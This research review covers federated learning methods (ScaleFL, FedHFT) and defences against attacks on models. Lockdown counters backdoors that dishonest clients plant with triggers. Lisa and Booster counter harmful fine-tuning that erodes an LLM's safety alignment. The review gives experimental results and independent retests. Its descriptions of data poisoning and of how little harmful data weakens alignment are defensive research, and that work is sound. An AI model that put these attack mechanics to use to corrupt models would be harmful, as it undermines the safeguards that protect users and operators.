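ScaleFL beat FedAvg in every comparison in 2023, but in the 2025 table it scores 0.3 to 1.0 points below FedAvg on four of the seven tasks. The main reason is that the 2025 FedAvg baseline trained the full model on every client, including those that ScaleFL treats as too weak for it. The 2023 baseline trained only the smallest model, because some clients could not hold a larger one.

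In the 2023 comparison, ScaleFL beats the simplest method that a mixed group of devices could run. In the 2025 comparison, it is slightly less accurate than training on a group in which every device is powerful, but it uses 38 per cent less memory on average. It also has the highest AgNews score in the table, above FedHFT. The 2025 test was easier for ScaleFL in one respect, because the weakest clients could run a quarter of the model instead of an eighth.

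Other researchers have compared ScaleFL with full-model training on CIFAR-100, with less consistent results. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptiveFL*, trained the full model on all clients. Lee, Fernandez-Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Early Exits for Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Clients*, trained it only on the quarter of clients that could hold it. The scores below are for clients with similar data.

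| Test | Network | Clients training the full model | Full-model training | ScaleFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | VGG16 | all | 40.71 | 32.17 |
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet18 | all | 35.08 | 40.46 |
| Lee and colleagues | DeiT-S | strongest quarter | 67.29 | 57.84 |

Jia and colleagues do confirm ScaleFL's advantage over HeteroFL. Its full model beat HeteroFL's in all twelve of their CIFAR settings.

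Lee and colleagues' result is the more serious challenge, because leaving out three-quarters of the clients gave a better model than including them through ScaleFL. They write that ScaleFL "often struggles to beat the naive baseline", and explain that its deeper layers see less data and that narrowed layers need retraining. But their scores are averages across four exits, and ScaleFL often did better than leaving clients out when computing power and memory were tightest, as they are for owners of weak devices.

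The type of network may also matter. DeiT-S is a transformer, like most language models, and had already been trained on a large set of images. *Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients* (2026) argues that narrowing a transformer can disrupt attention patterns formed in that earlier training, whereas the channels of older image networks are more independent. This cannot explain the poor result with VGG16, which is one of those older networks.

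### Federated fine-tuning in 2026

Researchers still use ScaleFL as a baseline, for example in *FANS* (2026) and *Representation-Aligned Multi-Scale Personalization for Federated Learning* (2026). Some also still cut down the model itself. ScaleFL normally keeps the same block of weights for every client at a given level, whereas *FedFIbOS* (2026) uses Fisher information to choose the weights that matter most for each client's data. It reports better accuracy than HeteroFL and several newer methods but does not include ScaleFL in the comparison.

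For language models, much of the work now uses LoRA and gives weaker clients adapters of lower rank. *Align Before Aggregation* (2026) describes two ways to merge adapters of different ranks. HetLoRA pads the smaller adapters with zeros, and FLoRA stacks all the adapters into a larger one. Stacking avoids an error that arises when the server averages the two matrices of each adapter separately instead of averaging their products. Suppose one client's matrices are the numbers 1 and 1, and another's are 3 and 3. Their products are 1 and 9, which average 5, but averaging the matrices first gives 2 × 2 = 4.

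FedHFT also avoids this error because it multiplies before it merges, but this requires the slow decomposition on the server. *FLoRIST* (Ramesh and Dass, 2026) gets the same accurate merger by decomposing the stacked adapters, without building the full-size matrix. This saves time only when the clients' ranks add up to much less than the width of the matrix. In FedHFT's main experiment, the ranks of 50 clients, at 32 each, add up to 1,600, more than twice BERT-base's width of 768, so FLoRIST's method would save time only with far fewer clients per round or with wider models.

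Other methods change what a weak client receives. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026) replaces each adapter with several rank-one adapters, so clients can train different numbers of them. *FedHera* (2026) lets a client with a good connection download a larger adapter than it can train and keep the untrained part as a fixed reference. FedHFT does not distinguish between what a client can receive and what it can train.

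*MoE Router-Guided Clustering for Heterogeneous Federated Instruction Tuning* (2026) also clusters clients, but groups them by which of the model's many specialised parts, called experts, their data activate. FedHFT uses the clients' weight updates instead, so it also works with models without experts, such as BERT.

### What simulated clients leave out

ScaleFL's speed measurements come from one computer with an eight-core CPU. For FedHFT, Ilhan and colleagues ran the simulation on a data-centre GPU, timed the clients' training on a desktop graphics card and assumed a network speed. These tests don't show whether a model would fit on a phone or finish training there.

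The number of weights in a model is a poor guide to how much memory it uses. *PracMHBench* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared half-size versions of one network made by four methods. All had between 10.3 and 10.8 million weights, but their memory use on small Nvidia Jetson boards ranged from 593 to 1,220 MB. DepthFL, which uses early exits as ScaleFL does, used the most. It was among the best methods when computing power or communication was the limit, but lost that advantage when memory was the limit. The study did not test ScaleFL, but ScaleFL's budgets are also set in weights or operations, so a client could receive a model that meets its budget but does not fit in its memory.

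In *EdgeFlowerTune*, Geng, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on Android phones and Jetson boards. With a model of half a billion parameters, matching the adapter's rank to the device cut the time to reach 71 per cent accuracy on a yes-or-no question task from 6.65 hours to 3.07, but lowered the best accuracy by about one point. With a model of one billion parameters, every method that kept the whole model on the device ran out of memory. The only method that worked kept just the first layer on the device and the rest on the server. The researchers excluded iPhones because iOS shuts down background tasks that use a lot of memory.

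Real clients also drop out during training. Ilhan and colleagues simulated this for FedHFT by choosing a random share of clients in each round, and its scores fell by at most about 2.4 per cent. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much dropout can slow training. Geng and colleagues found that when half the clients dropped out, accuracy on one task barely changed, but training with ordinary LoRA took 289 hours instead of 158.

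Random choice also assumes that the clients who drop out are like those who stay. In practice, people with old phones or poor connections would probably drop out more often, and their data may differ from other people's. ScaleFL's simulations likewise do not link a client's data to its level. If the owners of weak phones wrote in a different dialect, for example, only the smallest block of ScaleFL's weights would be trained directly on their writing, and the full model might be less accurate for them than it is on average.

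Small physical tests are feasible. Jia and colleagues used 17 Raspberry Pi and Jetson computers, and *Just Talk Once* (2026) describes a network of two Jetson boards and three phones connected by Wi-Fi. Even these tests do not include clients that misbehave on purpose, a threat Ilhan worked on separately as a co-author of *Lockdown*, which Huang led.

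## Co-authored experiments on keeping fine-tuned language models safe

*Lockdown*, the first safety paper that Tiansheng Huang led and Ilhan co-authored, protects federated learning from dishonest clients. Their later safety papers deal with harmful fine-tuning on data from a company's customers.

### Author order and dates

*Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Ilhan is the fourth of its six authors. He is third on three later works about language models. Two are defences: *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which also appeared at NeurIPS, and *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues), an oral presentation at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. The third, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), is a survey that the group has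 kept updating into 2026.

Two closely related papers do not list Ilhan as an author. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) wrote *Vaccine*, and Huang and Liu wrote *Antidote* with three other researchers.

According to the survey, all five authors read papers and planned the structure together, Huang collected the literature and did the first analysis, and the others checked his classification. The author lists of *Lockdown*, *Lisa* and *Booster* do not show what Ilhan contributed.

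### From federated learning to safety

*Lockdown* defends a shared model against backdoors. A dishonest client plants a backdoor by training the model to give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small mark on an image. The model works normally on other inputs, so the attack is hard to notice. Huang and colleagues cite STDLens, an earlier 2023 paper on a similar threat, the hijacking of federated object detection. Chow led that work, and Ilhan was the fourth author.

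One possible defence, taken from efficiency research, is to prune the weights that carry the backdoor. Huang and colleagues found that this worked well on a model trained in one place but poorly on a federated one, where the backdoor's weights looked much like the others. To bring the attack's success rate down to about 30 per cent, they had to prune so heavily that accuracy fell by about 35 points.

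*Lockdown* instead restricts each client to a quarter of the weights from the start:

1. The server sends each client only the weights in its *mask*, the list of weights it may train.
2. The client trains them on its own data and drops the smallest from the mask. In the next round, it adds the same number of other weights, choosing those with the largest gradients.
3. After the last round, the server keeps a weight only if it is in the masks of at least 20 of the 40 clients, and sets the rest to zero.

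Honest clients have little use for weights that recognise the trigger, so few of their masks should include them.

In the main test, four of 40 simulated clients were attackers, and half of each attacker's images were poisoned. The images came from CIFAR-10, a ten-category counterpart of CIFAR-100, and were spread unevenly among the clients. Without a defence, the trigger worked 86.4 per cent of the time. *Lockdown* cut that to 3.4 per cent, while accuracy on normal images fell from 88.8 to 86.1 per cent. Krum, an older defence, cut the attack's success to 11.1 per cent but left accuracy at 43.4 per cent. *Lockdown* did not stop every attack the group tried.

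It also reduced the traffic in each round from 2.10 to 0.525 GB and produced a model a quarter of the original size. Huang and colleagues wanted a defence that needed no extra computation because clients are often weak devices, a constraint that ScaleFL and FedHFT were also designed around.

*Lisa* depends on a penalty that researchers had already used in federated learning to stop clients' models from drifting too far from the shared one.

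### How Lisa limits forgetting

Huang and colleagues first measured how little harmful data it takes to weaken a model's safety alignment. They aligned Meta's Llama 2 7B using safe answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, mostly from SST-2. When 5 per cent of the examples were harmful, the harmful score rose from 34.6 to 49.1. Accuracy on SST-2 stayed at 95.30 per cent, so a company that checked only the customer's task would miss the damage.

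A simple remedy is to alternate between training steps on alignment data and steps on the customer's data. With 10 per cent harmful data, alternating 500 steps of each lowered the harmful score from 51.6 to 46.0. But the company has to spend extra computation on the alignment steps in every customer's job. When the group cut them to 100 for every 900 steps on customer data, the score rose to 48.4.

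Huang and colleagues think drift is the probable cause. During a long run on customer data, the weights move towards values that suit only that data, and a short run on alignment data cannot bring them back. In their measurements, the run with the most alignment steps had the least drift and the lowest loss on alignment data.

*Lisa* adds a *proximal term*, a penalty on moving far from where the previous phase ended:

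Alignment phase: minimise a(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − w_u‖²

Customer phase: minimise u(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − w_a‖²

Here w is the model's weights, a(w) is the loss on alignment data and u(w) is the loss on customer data. The last customer phase ended at w_u and the last alignment phase at w_a. The constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

If a model has a single weight w, which the alignment phase leaves at 0, and u(w) = ½(w − 10)², then enough training on customer data without the penalty moves the weight to 10. With the penalty, the weight stops at 5 when ρ is 1 and at 2 when ρ is 4. A larger ρ therefore protects alignment better but limits how much the model can learn of the customer's task.

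The table gives results for SST-2, with 100 alignment steps for every 900 steps on customer data and ρ set to 1. *Vaccine* trains the model during alignment to keep refusing even when its internal representations are disturbed. VLGuard mixes alignment data into the customer's data.

| Method | Harmful score, no harmful data | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | Accuracy, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
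| No defence | 34.6 | 51.6 | 53.6 | 94.95 |
| Vaccine | 26.6 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 94.27 |
| VLGuard | 33.8 | 43.9 | 49.3 | 95.18 |
| Alternating only | 34.3 | 49.0 | 50.6 | 95.18 |
| Lisa | 34.9 | 40.2 | 43.6 | 94.84 |

When 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data was harmful, *Lisa* prevented about two-thirds of the rise in the harmful score with almost no loss of accuracy. The model still gave unsafe answers to two in five harmful prompts, mainly because the original alignment was weak.

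The trade-off was less consistent on harder tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *Lisa* lowered Llama 2's harmful score from 52.3 to 36.8, but accuracy also fell, from 22.1 to 17.9 per cent. With Mistral 7B, another open model, the harmful score fell from 46.9 to 36.7 and accuracy rose from 24.3 to 28.0 per cent.

A plain filter did about as well as *Lisa*. Huang and colleagues removed the examples that a moderation model flagged as harmful, then fine-tuned normally. Across datasets with 10 to 100 per cent harmful data, the harmful score averaged 39.1 with the filter, 39.9 with *Lisa* and 34.2 with both. The same moderation model calculated the harmful score, which may have made the filter look more effective than it was. *Lisa* is probably most useful for the harmful examples that a filter misses.

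### How Booster rehearses an attack

*Lisa* made each fine-tuning job take about 8 per cent longer. *Booster* does its work earlier, during alignment, so the company pays for it once. Huang and colleagues assume that the company has a set of harmful questions with harmful answers, and they use it to simulate what a bad customer dataset would do:

minimise a(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α g/‖g‖)]

As before, a(w) is the loss on alignment data. h(w) is the loss on the harmful answers, which is high when the model is unlikely to produce them, and g is the gradient of h. Subtracting α g/‖g‖ moves the weights a distance α in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest. The bracketed term is the amount by which this step lowers the harmful loss, and λ sets how heavily that reduction is penalized.

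If the simulated step lowers one model's harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.4, the penalty with λ at 5 is 3.0. If the step lowers another model's loss from 2.0 to 1.9, the penalty is only 0.5. The second model starts closer to giving harmful answers but is harder to push further toward them. In the experiments, the *Booster* model likewise began fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than the undefended model, but its loss fell more slowly and ended higher.

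An exact solution would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model, so Huang and colleagues treat the part of the calculation that needs them as constant. Each training step still needs three gradients instead of one. Alignment took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54 and used 8.5 GB more memory, but later fine-tuning had no extra overhead.

The main experiments used 5,000 alignment examples, 5,000 harmful examples for the simulation and 1,000 customer examples, of which 10 per cent were harmful. For AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the number of customer examples was 700. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the task score, for Llama 2 7B.

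| Task | No defence | Lisa | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 33.7; 93.12 | 23.7; 92.32 | 28.3; 93.69 | 8.3; 93.23 |
| AgNews | 30.7; 85.90 | 16.8; 83.20 | 25.2; 86.10 | 7.1; 87.20 |
| GSM8K | 14.8; 15.20 | 5.1; 12.00 | 3.7; 15.30 | 6.4; 17.10 |
| AlpacaEval | 40.7; 45.67 | 14.3; 41.35 | 43.4; 44.71 | 36.7; 45.19 |

*Booster* was much safer than *Lisa* on the two classification tasks, but *Lisa* was much safer on AlpacaEval, the task most like ordinary chatbot use. Their average harmful scores were almost equal (14.6 for *Booster* and 15.0 for *Lisa*), and *Booster* had the better average task score (60.7 against 57.2).

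The method also worked on newer models. On SST-2, it lowered the harmful score from 64.3 to 11.2 for Google's Gemma 2 9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 for Alibaba's Qwen2 7B.

These scores are not comparable with those in the *Lisa* paper, because the group used a different version of the alignment data for *Booster* and the undefended model was much better aligned. An undefended Llama 2 fine-tuned on clean SST-2 data scored 1.3, compared with 34.6 in the *Lisa* paper.

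*Booster*'s protection weakened as the customer's dataset grew. When the dataset increased from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, with 10 per cent still harmful, its harmful score on SST-2 rose from 8.3 to 50.9. At the larger size, *Lisa* scored 51.5 and a model with no defence scored 75.3. *Booster* also needs careful tuning. With 1,000 customer examples, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the score from 8.3 to 72.4, far worse than with no defence. With only 500 alignment examples, the score was 26.6.

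### The survey's division of defences

Huang and colleagues sort defences by when the company applies them:

- **Pre-training:** remove harmful text from the data that the model first learns from.
- **Alignment:** make the aligned model harder to corrupt later, as *Vaccine* and *Booster* do.
- **Fine-tuning:** change how the model learns from the customer's data. *Lisa* belongs here, as do filters and changes to the model's standing instructions.
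- **After fine-tuning:** repair the finished model. *Antidote* does this by removing weights that it identifies as harmful.

The *Booster* paper includes only the last three stages. The group added pre-training in the survey, and one of the examples for that stage is a 2025 study that filtered the original training data.

They also describe two ways a defence could fully succeed. The model could be unable to learn the harmful examples, or it could learn them without becoming more likely to answer other harmful questions. They know of no successful attempt at the second. They think filtering is not enough by itself, because the moderation model they tested missed 7.71 per cent of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64 per cent of harmless ones.

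Ilhan also co-authored two papers on alignment itself. *Safety Tax* (2025) is about the reasoning ability a model loses when developers align it for safety. H3Fusion (2026), led by Selim Furkan Tekin, combines several aligned models into one that is meant to be helpful, harmless and honest.

### Tests by other groups

Published results for these defences are hard to compare because researchers choose their own tests. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, looked at 24 recent defences and found that over 60 per cent had been tested on a combination of datasets used for no other defence. They built a common set of tests and used it to evaluate *Lisa*, *Vaccine* and plain LoRA fine-tuning, but not *Booster*.

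They started from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which Meta had already aligned, and fine-tuned it on seven tasks with 0, 5 or 30 per cent harmful data. They replaced the harmful score with an attack success rate, the share of answers to harmful prompts that contained no refusal phrase. This measure can count a harmless answer as a failure, so they also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful).

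When models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with 30 per cent harmful data, *Lisa* reduced the attack success rate from 38.5 per cent with plain LoRA to 18.6 per cent, and the average rating from 3.53 to 2.01. It did not reduce the models' general knowledge.

On clean data, however, *Lisa* made the model less safe. Attack success rates were 12 to 25 per cent for plain LoRA and *Vaccine* but reached 39 per cent for *Lisa*. The extra training could have weakened Meta's original alignment, which may have been better than the alignment data that *Lisa* added. A company usually cannot tell in advance which customers' data are harmful, so it would have to apply *Lisa* to customers with clean data too.

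*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested *Booster* with more harmful data than its developers used. *Booster*'s harmful score on SST-2 was 40.6 with 30 per cent harmful data, 68.4 with 40 per cent and 77.2 with 50 per cent, after which it levelled off. The paper's new method, which gives less weight to customer examples that conflict with the alignment data, stayed below 2 throughout. For smaller shares of harmful data, the figures for *Lisa* and *Booster* match those in the *Booster* paper to the decimal, so Hu and colleagues probably copied them. Li Shen has also written papers with Huang, so the two groups are not entirely separate.

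*Booster* did worse in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which tests fine-tuning of all a model's weights instead of a LoRA adapter. On average across nine combinations of harmful training data and safety test, attacks succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time with *Booster* and 54.7 per cent with ordinary safety training, so *Booster* gave no measurable protection. The researchers assumed an attacker who has a copy of the model, whereas Huang and colleagues designed *Booster* for a company that keeps control of the fine-tuning. The result is therefore more relevant to openly released models than to a company's fine-tuning service.

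Both tests of *Booster* come from researchers proposing a rival method, who had more reason to tune their own method than *Booster*. But the *Booster* paper already shows that protection weakens as the share or amount of harmful data grows, so Hu and colleagues' result is not surprising.

Huang's group has acknowledged some of these limits. They say that harmful scores rise as the amount of harmful data increases, and call this a common weakness of alignment-stage defences. Their paper *Antidote*, first posted about two weeks before *Booster*, reports that existing defences fail under some training settings. In the updated survey, they repeat that finding for early defences and describe later work as a response to it. They also list *SafeTuneBed* among the first attempts at a common benchmark.
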